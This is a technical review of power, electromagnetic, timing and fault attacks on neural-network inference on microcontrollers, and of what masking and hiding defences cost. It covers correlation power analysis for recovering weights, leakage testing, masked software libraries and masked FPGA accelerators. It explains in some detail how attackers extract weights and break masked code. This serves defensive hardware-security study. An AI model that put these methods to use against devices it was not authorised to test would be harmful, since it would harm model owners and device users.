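# Protecting machine-learning inference on microcontrollers against side-channel and fault attacks, and what the protection costs

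## Neural networks on microcontrollers and the physical attacks they face

A microcontroller is a single low-cost chip that holds a processor, memory and peripherals. It typically has kilobytes of working memory and a clock in the megahertz range, and it is used in products such as wearable health monitors and industrial sensors. Engineers now run small neural networks on these chips, which is called TinyML. They first train the network on a larger computer, so the microcontroller only does inference, which means running the trained network on an input to get an answer.

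Running inference on the device avoids the need to contact a server, but it also gives anyone who holds the device physical access to the network. An attacker with an oscilloscope can record how much power the chip draws while it computes, and use the recording to work out the numbers inside the network. They can also use a pulse generator to disturb the chip in the middle of a computation and change its answer. Defences exist against both attacks, most of them developed for cryptography, but they require extra silicon, time or memory. These demands matter because the network often uses most of the memory already.

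### What the chip computes

A network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function σ:

y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights are numbers set by training, and they are usually the secret worth protecting. A multiply-accumulate, or MAC, multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. MACs make up most of the work. The activation function is non-linear. The most common, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise; the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any sum into the range from 0 to 1. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked a very small network with seven inputs followed by layers of five, four and three neurons. It has 35 + 20 + 12 = 67 weights and needs 67 MACs for each inference.

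Useful networks are much larger. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences for machine learning on microcontrollers, gives the example of a network that recognises spoken keywords. It needs 216 KB of SRAM, the working memory that holds inputs and intermediate results, and 687 KB of flash, the permanent storage that holds weights and program. On a board with 320 KB of SRAM and 1 MB of flash, that leaves about 100 KB of SRAM and a little over 300 KB of flash for everything else, including defences. The survey lists three typical boards, with clocks of 120, 150 and 216 MHz, between 340 KB and 1 MB of working memory, and 1 or 2 MB of storage. It compares them with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with 8 GB of memory and a 2.4 GHz clock.

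### Who attacks, and what for

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) sorts attackers by whether they only observe the device or also interfere with it, and by whether they need to touch it. On a microcontroller, the main worry is an attacker who can touch the device. In the usual scenario, the attacker buys the product, feeds it chosen inputs and takes as many measurements as they like. They may want the weights because training was expensive, or because the weights make it easier to craft inputs that fool the network.

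Other attackers want a person's data. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) gives the example of a fitness tracker that classifies heart signals. The attacker studies one tracker in advance, then takes measurements while the victim's tracker runs and uses them to reconstruct the victim's signal. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) covers a newer aim, membership inference, which means finding out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Some attackers only want the model to give a wrong answer.

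### Why power, emission and timing depend on the data

A side channel is any physical quantity that varies with the data a chip is processing, and the standard example is power consumption. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works on a simple microcontroller. Before each instruction, the chip sets all the wires of its data bus to 0, then loads a value onto them. Each wire that rises to 1 draws current, so the power depends on the number of 1s in the value, called its Hamming weight. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. Where a circuit overwrites an old value without clearing it first, the number of bits that change, called the Hamming distance, predicts the power better.

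The same currents create a small electromagnetic field, which a probe close to the chip can pick up. The field carries much the same information as the supply line, and the attacker can measure it without cutting into the board's wiring.

Execution time leaks data when a program takes different paths for different values. Many microcontrollers have no floating-point hardware, so a software routine multiplies floating-point numbers, which are stored as a sign, an exponent and a fraction (or mantissa). On some chips, that routine takes longer for some fractions than for others. A ReLU that tests the sign of a sum and then branches takes a different number of clock cycles for positive and negative sums.

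### Recovering one weight

Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses this dependence to recover a weight. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace of the chip's power over time for each run. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker then calculates the product the chip would have computed on each input and takes the product's Hamming weight as the predicted power. The attacker picks the value whose predictions best match the measurements, as scored by Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together.

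A toy example with invented measurements shows the arithmetic. The secret weight is 5, the attacker's guesses are 3, 5 and 7, and there are five traces. With input 3 and guess 5, the product is 15, which is 1111 in binary. That has four 1s, so the prediction is 4.

| Input | Measured power | Prediction if w = 3 | Prediction if w = 5 | Prediction if w = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
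| 3 | 3.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with measured power | | −0.23 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The correct guess scores highest, but 7 scores almost as high because, with only five traces, a single high reading largely determines the result. Real attacks use hundreds or thousands of traces. They also repeat the calculation at every point in the trace, since the attacker rarely knows exactly when the multiplication happens.

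If the attacker had also considered 10, it would have tied exactly with 5 however many traces were collected, because doubling a number shifts its bits one place and leaves the count of 1s unchanged. The attacker can break the tie by looking at a different value, such as the running sum after the next product is added. The running sum also lets the attacker recover the neuron's remaining weights. *Double Strike* (2026) explains that an attacker who knows the weights up to some point can predict the sum for each candidate for the next weight, test the candidates by correlation, and move on. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs of the following layer. The effort grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

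Weights are in one respect an easier target than cryptographic keys, because a weight that is slightly off still works, while a single wrong bit makes a key useless. In one of their tests, Batina and colleagues recovered a weight of 0.89 as 0.890625, an error that hardly matters to a neural network.

### Testing for leakage without attacking

A failed attack is weak evidence that a device is safe, since a better attacker may come along. Evaluators therefore also use a leakage test, often under the name TVLA (test vector leakage assessment), which asks only whether the traces depend on the data at all. They record one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, then compare the groups at each instant:

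t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / number in A + variance of B / number in B)

A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 signals leakage. With large groups and no real difference between them, chance produces a score that extreme about seven times in a million.

A high t-score shows that the device leaks information, but it doesn't show that an attacker could recover the weights from the leak. Passing the test with a low score counts only for the number of traces used, because t grows with the square root of that number for a given difference in means. A device that passes at ten thousand traces may therefore fail at a million.

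Maji and colleagues applied a variant of the test to a ReLU they had rewritten to run in constant time, meaning that its running time does not depend on the data. Their branch-free code builds a word of all 1s for a positive sum or all 0s for a negative one, then combines that word with the sum bit by bit. When they compared power traces for positive and negative inputs, the score passed 4.5 after about 25 measurements. The rewrite had removed the timing leak, but power consumption still depended on the sign of the input. This is unsurprising because a word of all 1s and a word of all 0s have the largest possible difference in Hamming weight.

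### What attackers have recovered so far

When Batina and colleagues published their attack in 2018, they knew of no public neural-network implementation with any side-channel protection. They worked mainly on the ATmega328P, an 8-bit chip, and opened its package to place an electromagnetic probe close to the silicon. They identified the activation function from how long it took to run. In 2,000 measurements of each function, ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average and softmax, a function used in output layers, took about 814. Sigmoid and tanh were hard to tell apart by their averages (189 and 185 microseconds), but their times varied with the input in different patterns.

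The researchers could count the neurons by eye because multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace. The borders between layers were less clear. To decide whether a neuron was in the same layer as the neurons before it or in the next layer, they ran correlation power analysis (CPA) twice, first assuming that it shared those neurons' inputs and then that it took their outputs as its inputs. They kept the assumption that gave the higher correlation. With 1,000 traces, CPA recovered the weights to about two decimal places. They then applied the method to a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3, where the signal is noisier.

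In 2021, Maji and colleagues recovered weights with much less statistical analysis, using timing and features visible in single power traces. To find integer weights, they set all but one of a neuron's inputs to zero and raised the remaining input step by step from 0 to 255. When the sum changes sign, the ReLU's running time changes too. In their example, the bias is 108 and the change for one input comes at 36, so the weight must be −108/36 = −3. The attacker doesn't need to know the bias in advance, because the points where the sign changes for several inputs together usually fit only one bias value. For floating-point weights, they also compared multiplication times with a table they had measured beforehand.

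On a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, the method recovered whole-number and one-bit weights exactly, and floating-point weights to within 1%. The leaks it relies on also appeared on an Arm Cortex-M0+ and on a RISC-V chip that the researchers designed. The method needs the duration of each operation, which is easy to measure on a processor that runs one operation at a time but hard on an accelerator, a dedicated circuit that does many MACs at once.

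Later attacks target newer chips and exact values. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) includes a CPA on an unprotected network on a Cortex-M4, testing 401 candidates for each weight. The most precise result is from Fillo and colleagues (October 2026), who recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight, also on a Cortex-M4. Their success rate was 99% with 171 traces and 100% with 263 or more.

They used profiling, which means first studying a device under their own control. They recorded 50,000 traces with 500 random sets of weights and learned what the power consumption looks like for each Hamming weight of the product. They then searched for the secret weight that made the new traces most likely, starting with a coarse grid and refining it because trying all four billion 32-bit patterns would take too long. Three conditions favoured the attacker: they recovered only the first weight the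 network uses, whose input the attacker chooses freely; the firmware raised a signal just before the computation began; and the profiling traces came from the board under attack, whereas a real attacker would normally have to profile another board of the same type. Multiplying 171 by the number of weights in a product would therefore not give a reliable estimate. Trace counts are also highly dependent on the platform, according to *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues.

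### Changing the answer

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly. Two types of fault matter most for inference. A bit change corrupts one or more bits of a value while it is stored or being moved. For example, an 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which the processor interprets as −123. An instruction skip makes the processor pass over one instruction. If that instruction is the jump back to the start of the loop that computes a neuron's sum, the sum stops early. Attack models for ordinary cryptographic software on these chips are similar. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026), which covers an encryption scheme, allows the attacker one fault per run, which may skip an instruction, set a state to zero or substitute a value.

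The cheapest way to cause a fault is a glitch, a short disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil can cause a fault without electrical contact. A laser can hit a chosen spot on the chip with high precision and good repeatability, but it requires a laboratory bench.

Huckelberry and colleagues describe fault attacks as costly, risky for the target device and often in need of a nation state's tools. That description fits laser attacks better than glitching, which they say takes little more than another microcontroller or a reprogrammable chip to drive the clock or power supply. Their evidence on flipped weight bits may not carry over to microcontrollers, because it comes from an attack on weights in DRAM, the main memory of larger computers, while microcontrollers keep their weights in flash and SRAM.

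### Defences and how to count their cost

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares and computes on the shares, so that no single intermediate value depends on the secret. Hiding leaves the values as they are and makes the traces harder to use by adding noise, changing the order or timing of operations, or evening out power consumption. Constant-time code removes differences in running time. Redundancy protects against faults by adding computation or circuitry that detects or corrects errors, for instance by doing the work twice and comparing the results. Sensors monitor the power supply or clock and raise an alarm when it deviates from its normal range. Memory locks stop an outsider from reading or rewriting the chip's contents through its debugging port.

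Their costs are measured in different units for finished chips and prototypes, with no fixed rate for converting between them. For a finished chip, the main measure is die area, the square millimetres of silicon a circuit takes up, because a larger area raises the price. For a prototype on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, researchers instead count lookup tables, which compute small logic functions, and flip-flops, which each store one bit.

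The running time of a software defence is measured in clock cycles, which can be converted to seconds if the clock rate is known. For example, 6,100 cycles take about 0.8 milliseconds on the 7.37 MHz chip in the experiment by Fillo and colleagues. Energy per inference determines how long a battery lasts. The type of memory a defence uses also matters, because SRAM is scarcer than flash. Masking needs fresh random numbers on every run, and the generator that supplies them adds area or time, so a figure that omits it is too low. Overhead is the increase over the unprotected version, so 64% overhead means 1.64 times the original and 100% means double.

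### Two conclusions from 2024, and the figures behind them

Huckelberry and colleagues concluded that the most robust and most common defences against side-channel and fault attacks require too much die area and computation for TinyML devices. They also found that many of the protections manufacturers build into ordinary microcontrollers offer little robustness.

They cite two sources for the cost of masking. According to a 2015 paper by DeTrano and colleagues, first-order masking, the simplest kind, which uses two shares, either doubles the computing time of the S-box in AES or needs more than 64 KB for precomputed tables. AES is the standard cipher for bulk encryption, and the S-box is the table it applies to each byte. Thomas Messerges's 2000 doctoral thesis gives a worst case of more than seven times the cycles and eleven times the RAM.

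Both figures describe cryptography, the subject of the thesis. The 64 KB is presumably the size of the tables for a masked S-box, which needs a separate 256-byte table for each of the 256 values a random byte can take. Neural networks have no S-box, and their sums of products don't need such tables. Even if inference did need an extra 64 KB, that would fit in the flash left free in the survey's own keyword-spotting example. The figures may still be roughly right for inference, but nobody measured them for it.

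The third figure did come from neural networks, but its meaning changed as later papers cited it. Huckelberry and colleagues write that constant-time activation functions take much more computation, with multiplications taking twice as long. They cite another survey, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021), which took the doubling from Maji and colleagues. In the original, the doubling is the slowdown from a constant-time replacement for floating-point multiplication on the 8-bit ATmega328P, where the average rose from about 148 cycles to 300, and is unrelated to activation functions.

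The replacement also made additions faster, which kept the overhead for a run of 25 MACs to 25% (8,541 cycles, up from 6,828). On the 32-bit Cortex-M0+, the same 25 MACs fell from 8,406 cycles to 2,258. The constant-time ReLU was slower than the ordinary one for whole numbers but faster for floating-point numbers. At worst, these results show a doubling in cycles, on the oldest type of chip in the experiment.

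The survey's first conclusion names die area first, but the survey gives no figures for how much area masking or redundant circuitry takes up. It cites earlier literature for the claim that both take up a lot. The claim is plausible, and surely true for a large enough network on a small enough chip, but a designer can't tell from it at what network and chip sizes the area becomes a problem.

The evidence for the second conclusion is documentation, mainly a security guide from the chip maker STMicroelectronics. According to Huckelberry and colleagues, the memory locks on some of its smallest chips leave the SRAM readable or cover as little as 512 bytes of code. The error correction repairs a single wrong bit and detects two, and the voltage detector responds only to voltage glitches. The documentation shows these gaps, but the survey included no attacks to test how long any of the protections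 hold.

In the abstract of a later version of the survey, Huckelberry and colleagues still find that existing defences impose "prohibitive overhead", and they call for new lightweight ones. The abstract contains no new figures for this overhead and no separate mention of the built-in protections.

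## Masked inference in software on Arm Cortex-M processors

Developers can add masking to microcontrollers already on sale because it changes only the program. The 2024 survey judged its overhead too high based on figures from cryptography, but researchers have also measured that overhead on neural networks, first in 2022 and again in 2026.

### Computing on two shares

When an integer result is too large for its register, the processor drops the top bits, so the arithmetic is modulo a power of two. With 8-bit numbers, the modulus is 256, so 300 becomes 44.

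Suppose the input is 100 and the weight is 3. Before computing, the chip draws a random number, say 63, and splits 100 into two shares, 63 and 37. It multiplies each share by 3, which gives 189 and 111. These add up to 300, the same as 3 × 100, or 44 modulo 256. On the next run the chip draws a new random number, so the shares change but the answer doesn't.

| Run | Shares of 100 | Shares times 3 | Sum | 1s in the first product |
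| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63, 37 | 189, 111 | 44 | 6 |
| 2 | 200, 156 | 88, 212 | 44 | 3 |
| 3 | 9, 91 | 27, 17 | 44 | 4 |

The last column shows why this defeats correlation power analysis. For the correct guess of 3, the attacker predicts a product with three 1s, which is what an unprotected chip would produce every time. The masked chip multiplies the shares instead of 100, and the attacker can't predict those products without the random number. Neither share alone reveals anything about the input, because for every possible input exactly one random number makes the second share 37. The correct guess therefore correlates with the traces no better than the wrong ones.

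Splitting the input does not hide the weight. The chip still loads an unmasked 3 from memory on every run, and an attacker who averages enough traces of that load, and has a similar chip to compare with, can learn that the value has two 1s in binary, which cuts the candidates from 256 to 28. The products also leak a little. A random share times 3 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, with four 1s on average, but a random share times 4 always ends in two 0s and has three 1s on average.

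Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues (2022), in *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, split both the weights and the inputs into shares. Their program stores the weight shares, re-randomises them before each inference, and never recombines them into the original weights.

### Where the extra work comes from

To add two split numbers, the chip adds the first shares to each other, the second shares to each other, and so on, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of shares. Multiplying two split numbers takes more work because the chip multiplies every share of one by every share of the other. That takes four products with two shares, nine with three and sixteen with four.

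Split the weight 3 into 250 and 9, which add up to 259, or 3 modulo 256. The masked multiplication keeps two running sums and starts them at −r and r, where r is a fresh random number. With r = 20, the sums come out as follows, modulo 256:

first sum: −20 + 63 × 9 + 37 × 250 = 69

second sum: 20 + 63 × 250 + 37 × 9 = 231

They add up to 300, which reduces to 44 again. Without r, each running sum would mix both shares of the input with both shares of the weight, and its distribution would depend on the secrets. A neuron needs only one r for its whole sum, however many inputs it has.

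The activation function, ReLU, poses a different problem because its output depends on whether the sum is positive, which neither share reveals. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, the patterns from 128 to 255 represent negative numbers. In the second run of the table, the input 100 is positive, but both of its shares, 200 and 156, look negative. The true sign depends on the carries out of all the lower bits, and the chip can't add the shares to find it because that would expose the sum.

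A second kind of sharing gets around this. Its shares combine by exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ. For example, 100 is 63 XOR 91. XOR has no carries, so the sign bit of the value is just the XOR of the two shares' sign bits. Converting additive shares to XOR shares is laborious, however. The routine in the 2022 library computes the carries under a mask, one bit position at a time, which takes 31 rounds for a 32-bit number. The program then converts the sign bit back into additive shares and multiplies it by the sum. One ReLU uses five fresh random numbers, two for each conversion and one for the multiplication. Argmax, which picks the output with the highest score, needs the sign of a difference for every comparison, so it requires the same laborious conversion.

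Athanasiou and colleagues counted the operations in a layer with n inputs and m neurons. Masking raises the number of multiplications from mn + m to 4mn + 36m, and the number of bitwise operations from m to 132m. The relative overhead is highest for the smallest networks. In a layer with only seven inputs, like the first layer of the small network that Fillo and colleagues attacked, the multiplications grow eightfold, and the bitwise operations outnumber them. In a layer with 784 inputs, the multiplications grow 4.04 times, because the 4mn term dominates.

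### What a masked network costs

The 2022 library consists of masked building blocks for sums of products, ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) and the other steps of a network. The proofs assume an attacker who can observe any one intermediate value, and show that no single value depends on a secret. They also show a stronger property, strong non-interference, which roughly means that each block re-randomises its outputs. Without it, two blocks that are safe separately may be unsafe in sequence, because an output share of the first can still contain an input share that the second block then combines with the other share of the same input.

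The original method was nearly impractical because it needed so many random numbers. A layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons used 406,016 of them for each inference, almost all to re-randomise the weights. Athanasiou and colleagues then proved that one random number can serve all the weights of a layer and that the neurons can share the rest, reducing the count to nine. On a network with one hidden layer of 15 neurons, inference took 105,952 cycles unprotected, 3.55 million with the original masking (33.5 times as many) and 596,193 with the reduced version (5.6 times as many). The masked figures include the time to generate the random numbers in software.

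In tests on nine networks for recognising handwritten digits, accuracy changed by between −0.33 and +0.19 percentage points. Fully connected networks slowed down by 5.4 to 5.6 times. Two convolutional networks, which slide a small set of weights across an image, slowed down by 3.3 and 2.3 times. The paper therefore summarises the slowdown as about 2 to 5 times.

Nearly all of these measurements come from a desktop computer with a 3.4 GHz Intel processor. The exception is the 15-neuron network, which the researchers also ran on a Cortex-M4, where the slowdown was again a factor of 5.6. That is reassuring for fully connected networks, but the convolutional figures may not carry over as well. Based on their operation counts, convolutional networks should also slow down about fourfold. The researchers attribute the smaller slowdown they measured to data locality, meaning that consecutive steps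 reuse values the processor has just fetched. A desktop processor has large caches that speed up this reuse, while a Cortex-M4 has little or no data cache.

Memory looks like the harder limit. The library stores every number as two 32-bit shares, which takes twice the memory of its unmasked version. To fit even this 15-neuron network on the Cortex-M4, the researchers had to cut its inputs from 784 to 250. The full-size version has 11,910 weights, which take about 95 KB as shares. The keyword spotter from the survey uses 216 KB of working memory on a board with 320 KB, so doubling that would exceed the board's memory. The increase would be larger for a network with 8-bit weights, since each weight would grow from one byte to eight.

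Part of this memory use is avoidable. In the reduced version, every weight in a layer has the same random number as its second share, so a program could in principle store that number once per layer. Athanasiou and colleagues left a more compact library for later work.

A leakage test checked the proofs on a real chip, an STM32F407 (a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz), using a board that bypasses the voltage regulator to give a cleaner signal. The test showed heavy leakage at 100,000 traces with the random numbers switched off, but with them on, the score stayed within 4.5 for a million traces for both the original and the reduced version. This is a good result for a very small network, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. A PC generated the shares and random numbers and sent them to the board. A product would have to generate them on the chip, where the generator might also leak.

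### Finding the sign with small tables

In binarized networks, every weight is −1 or 1 and the activation function returns only the sign of the sum. For these networks, *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes masked activation and argmax blocks that look up the sign in tables.

Three of the four researchers describe a version of the method in a patent application, *Method and System for Side Channel Countermeasure for Activation Function* (Kim, Shin and Jung, 2026). The sum arrives as two shares, x − r and r. The program takes the lowest two bits of each share and looks up the carry from adding them. The table returns the carry already masked with a random bit, so the true carry never appears. A second table takes the next two bits of each share and the masked carry. The program reuses this table until it reaches the top two bits, where a third table returns the masked sign. A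 16-bit sum takes eight lookups. Each table has only four or five input bits, so it needs only 16 or 32 entries, which take much less memory than the 64 KB of tables that the survey cited as a drawback of masking.

According to Shin and colleagues, their binarized network performs 42% better than the 2022 method and keeps its accuracy, because they found and removed flawed blocks that had been degrading it. Truncation probably caused the degradation. The 2022 library stores fractions as whole numbers, so it must cut off surplus digits after each sum of products. Because it does this on each share separately, the last digit is often off by one, and about once in 33,000 times at the library's settings, the result is badly wrong. A network with weights of −1 and 1 can skip this step. The improvement in accuracy is probably small, though, since Athanasiou and colleagues lost at most 0.11 percentage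 points on their own binarized network.

If the 2022 operation counts are a fair guide, the tables alone can't account for the 42% gain. The code published with *ARMOR* runs a network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. In the hidden layer, the old ReLU accounts for less than 3% of the masked operations, so eliminating them would save little. Most of the gain presumably comes from the removed blocks or from sums that take less computation. The published code counts cycles on an Intel or AMD processor, so the size of the gain on a Cortex-M remains uncertain. If the 42% is a reduction in cycles, the slowdown for a binarized network of this shape falls from a factor of about 5.4 to a little over 3.

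### When shares meet inside the processor

The proofs assume that each intermediate value leaks separately, but a processor can leak two values in combination when one overwrites the other. If a program splits the secret 100 into the XOR shares 63 and 91, loads 63 into a register and later overwrites it with 91, the bits that flip are the 1s of 63 XOR 91, which is 100. The power drawn at that moment therefore depends on the Hamming weight of the secret, and the attack that masking was supposed to stop works again, even though the program never combines the shares and a programmer reading it would find nothing wrong.

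Such overwrites are difficult to avoid because some of the storage is hidden from the programmer. Zeitschner and Moradi describe an example on a Cortex-M0+ in *PoMMES*. Their program loaded one share from memory and, several instructions later, loaded the other share into a different register. They put a harmless store between the two loads to clear any leftover value, but the leakage test still showed a leak. When they replaced the store with a harmless load, the leak vanished. They concluded that loads and stores leave their last values in separate hidden buffers, which the chip's instruction manual doesn't mention.

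The 2022 library is written in C, and Athanasiou and colleagues set leakage of this kind aside as a separate question. Their use of a single random number per layer may make it worse. If the program loads two neighbouring weights in succession, both masked with the same number, the count of flipped bits depends on the difference between the weights and is always zero when they are equal. The leakage test on the six-neuron network detected no leakage, but another compiler version may translate the same C code into different instructions. In *High-Order and Cortex-M4 First-Order Implementations of Masked FrodoKEM*, Gérard and Guerreau (2026) describe their plain C version of an encryption scheme as "naturally subject to leakage", so they wrote the basic blocks for the Cortex-M4 by hand in assembly.

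Tools can do part of this work. *Rosita* (2019) describes one that rewrites leaking machine code after compilation. On the cipher ChaCha, it removed over 99% of the leakage and increased running time by 64%. Zeitschner and Moradi's compiler *PoMMES* (2024) addresses leakage during compilation. It tracks which variables hold shares, chooses registers so that one share doesn't overwrite another, and inserts clearing instructions where that isn't possible. It assumes a worst-case processor with every known effect of this type, so a developer doesn't need to know the actual chip's design.

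They compiled four masked cryptographic routines and tested them on a Cortex-M0+ at 8 MHz. All four passed the leakage test at 100,000 traces, with both two and three shares. GCC, an ordinary compiler, produced leaking code for three of them even with optimisation off; the fourth, a very simple routine, passed by luck. The cycle counts below are for two shares.

| Routine | GCC, no optimisation | GCC, full optimisation | *PoMMES* | By hand |
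| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refreshing the shares | 136 | 60 | 282 | 41 |
| AND of two split values | 296 | 84 | 598 | 64 |
| Multiplication | 603 | 87 | 812 | 68 |
| AES S-box | 5,791 | 1,648 | 19,594 | none |

Zeitschner and Moradi report an overhead of 1.34 to 3.5 times relative to GCC with optimisation off, but few developers ship unoptimised code. Relative to fully optimised code, the overhead is 4.7 to 11.9 times, although that code leaks and so isn't a real alternative. The handwritten routines also passed the test at 100,000 traces, and their multiplication took 68 cycles, compared with 812 for the compiler's code. Even experts had to measure and guess repeatedly to write these routines, which may leak on the same processor from a different manufacturer. The effort might still be worthwhile for a neural network, because one short loop of multiplications accounts for most of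 the computation.

In *CoMEMS* (2026), Zeitschner and Moradi report effectively eliminating the slowdown while keeping the same worst-case assumptions. They checked six masked programs in simulation and with power measurements on Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3 chips. The baseline is again unoptimised code, so large speed gains may still be possible, because full optimisation makes GCC's own output for the AES S-box 3.5 times faster.

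### Masking depends on noise

Even if the shares never interact in the processor, an attacker can measure both and combine the measurements. For example, a secret bit might be split by XOR into two shares on a chip that draws one unit of current for every 1. If the secret is 0, the shares are 00 or 11 and the two readings add up to 0 or 2. If the secret is 1, the shares are 01 or 10 and the readings add up to 1. The average sum is 1 in both cases, so an attack that compares averages fails, but on a chip without noise a single trace is enough to tell the cases apart.

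Noise makes this hard because the attacker now has to distinguish the two cases by how widely the readings spread, and noise blurs the spread much more than it blurs the average. For n shares, the number of traces needed grows roughly with the nth power of the noise variance. If that variance is 100 times the signal variance, an attack takes on the order of 100 traces without masking, 10,000 with two shares and a million with three. If the two variances are about equal, extra shares add almost no protection.

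In *Breaking Masked Implementations with Many Shares on 32-bit Software Platforms*, Bronchain and Standaert (2021) attacked masked ciphers on Cortex-M0 and Cortex-M3 chips and found so little noise on the Cortex-M0 that masking was close to ineffective. Their published code breaks masked versions of the cipher Spook with three, four, six and eight shares, which had been the targets in a public attack contest. Masking can also fail because the processor handles several shares in parallel. *A Tale of Resilience* (2023) covers attacks that succeeded for this reason on two STM32 microcontrollers, even though the masked code was already protected against leakage from overwriting.

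These attacks were on ciphers, but there is little reason to expect neural networks to do better. When Athanasiou and colleagues repeated their leakage test using the spread of the readings instead of the average, their masked network failed within the same million traces. They had expected this, since two shares protect only against an attacker who uses one value at a time. They didn't try to recover weights from the leak. Reusing random numbers also helps an attacker who combines several values. In a layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, the same random number hides about 400,000 weights, and the chip handles it in every multiplication. An attacker can average those readings within a single trace, which removes much of the noise that the protection relies on. The proof doesn't cover this, because it assumes the attacker uses only one value.

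A developer can make traces noisier in software, for instance by shuffling the order of the multiplications, or can add shares. In the *PoMMES* measurements, going from two shares to three raised the time for a masked multiplication from 812 cycles to 1,918, a factor of 2.4, which is close to the 9/4 expected from the number of products. In a neural network, a third share would also add another full copy of every weight and intermediate result, unless the program stored the shares more compactly than the 2022 library does.

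## Masked accelerators on FPGAs, from MaskedNet to a RISC-V coprocessor

Masked software runs on processors whose hidden buffers may bring two shares together. Designers of a dedicated circuit can avoid this because they control where each value goes in every clock cycle. Anuj Dubey and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University, with colleagues at Intel and elsewhere, published a series of such circuits between 2020 and 2023, most of which addressed a weakness or overhead of an earlier one. The circuits are FPGA prototypes, so their size is given in cells, meaning lookup tables plus flip-flops.

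These accelerators all run binarized networks. Multiplying an input by a weight of 1 or −1 only keeps or flips its sign, so most of the work is addition. The overhead of masking therefore depends mostly on how the circuit adds.

### A first design and its leaking sign bit

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) starts from an unprotected accelerator that recognises handwritten digits. Its network has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs. A tree of adders sums all of a neuron's inputs in parallel. Each register in the second stage of the tree holds a sum of four inputs, with signs that depend on four weights, so an attacker using CPA has only 16 combinations to test. Attacks on this unmasked circuit succeeded with as few as 200 traces.

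To mask the sums, the researchers split each pixel a into a random number r and the difference a − r, and sent the two shares through the adder tree one after the other. The masked software in the previous section split values similarly, but its arithmetic wrapped around at a power of two. The adder tree instead widens at each stage to prevent overflow, so a − r can be negative, and its sign bit still depends on the pixel value that the share should conceal. With a random r between 0 and 255, a − r is positive about 78% of the time for a pixel value of 200, but only about 20% of the time for a pixel value of 50.

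The researchers addressed this leak with hiding. They built the sign logic from gates that compute every bit together with its opposite and reset both wires to 0 between calculations, so one of the two wires rises each time, whatever the sign is. But the two wires never match perfectly, and a statistical test could distinguish positive from negative after 40,000 traces.

The rest of the circuit is masked. A chain of 19 small tables finds the sign of each neuron's sum by passing a masked carry from bit to bit. The circuit compares two output scores, a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂, without adding up either one. It calculates a₁ − b₂ and a₂ − b₁, then uses the same chain to find the sign of their total.

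*MaskedNet* reports in its abstract that masking multiplies latency by 2.8 and area by 2.3. However, the paper's cycle counts show latency rising by a factor of only 2.3, from 3,192 cycles to 7,248 per inference. Most of the increase comes from using the same tree twice.

A first-order attack, which compares average readings, failed on the masked circuit with 100,000 traces. A second-order attack, which uses the spread of the readings, succeeded with about 3,700 traces. The board had unusually little noise, so this result is close to the worst case for the defender, but it fits the pattern in masked software.

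### Masking ordinary addition bit by bit

The sign-bit problem disappears if the circuit uses XOR shares throughout, because XOR never produces a negative number, but addition becomes difficult. Suppose the circuit has to add 6 and 3 in four-bit arithmetic, and has split 6 into 5 XOR 3 and 3 into 9 XOR 10. Adding the first shares gives 14, and adding the second shares gives 13. But 14 XOR 13 is 3, and the answer should be 9.

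The carries cause the error. When a circuit adds two bits a and b and an incoming carry c, it computes

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry = ab ⊕ bc ⊕ ca

where ⊕ is XOR and ab is 1 only if both bits are 1. The circuit can compute the sum separately on each share, but not the carry. If a is split into a₀ and a₁ and b into b₀ and b₁, then

ab = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

Combining just the first two terms gives a₀b, which exposes b whenever a₀ is 1. The circuit must therefore mix in a fresh random bit before combining any terms, for each of the three products at every bit position. A 20-bit addition takes up to 60 masked products and 60 random bits.

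The order in which signals arrive also matters. If the random bit reaches a gate slightly later than the other signals, the wire briefly carries the unprotected a₀b, which is enough to leak information. This unintended transient is called a glitch. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) prevented it with flip-flops that hold each signal until the next clock tick, so each bit position takes five cycles and a 20-bit addition takes 100.

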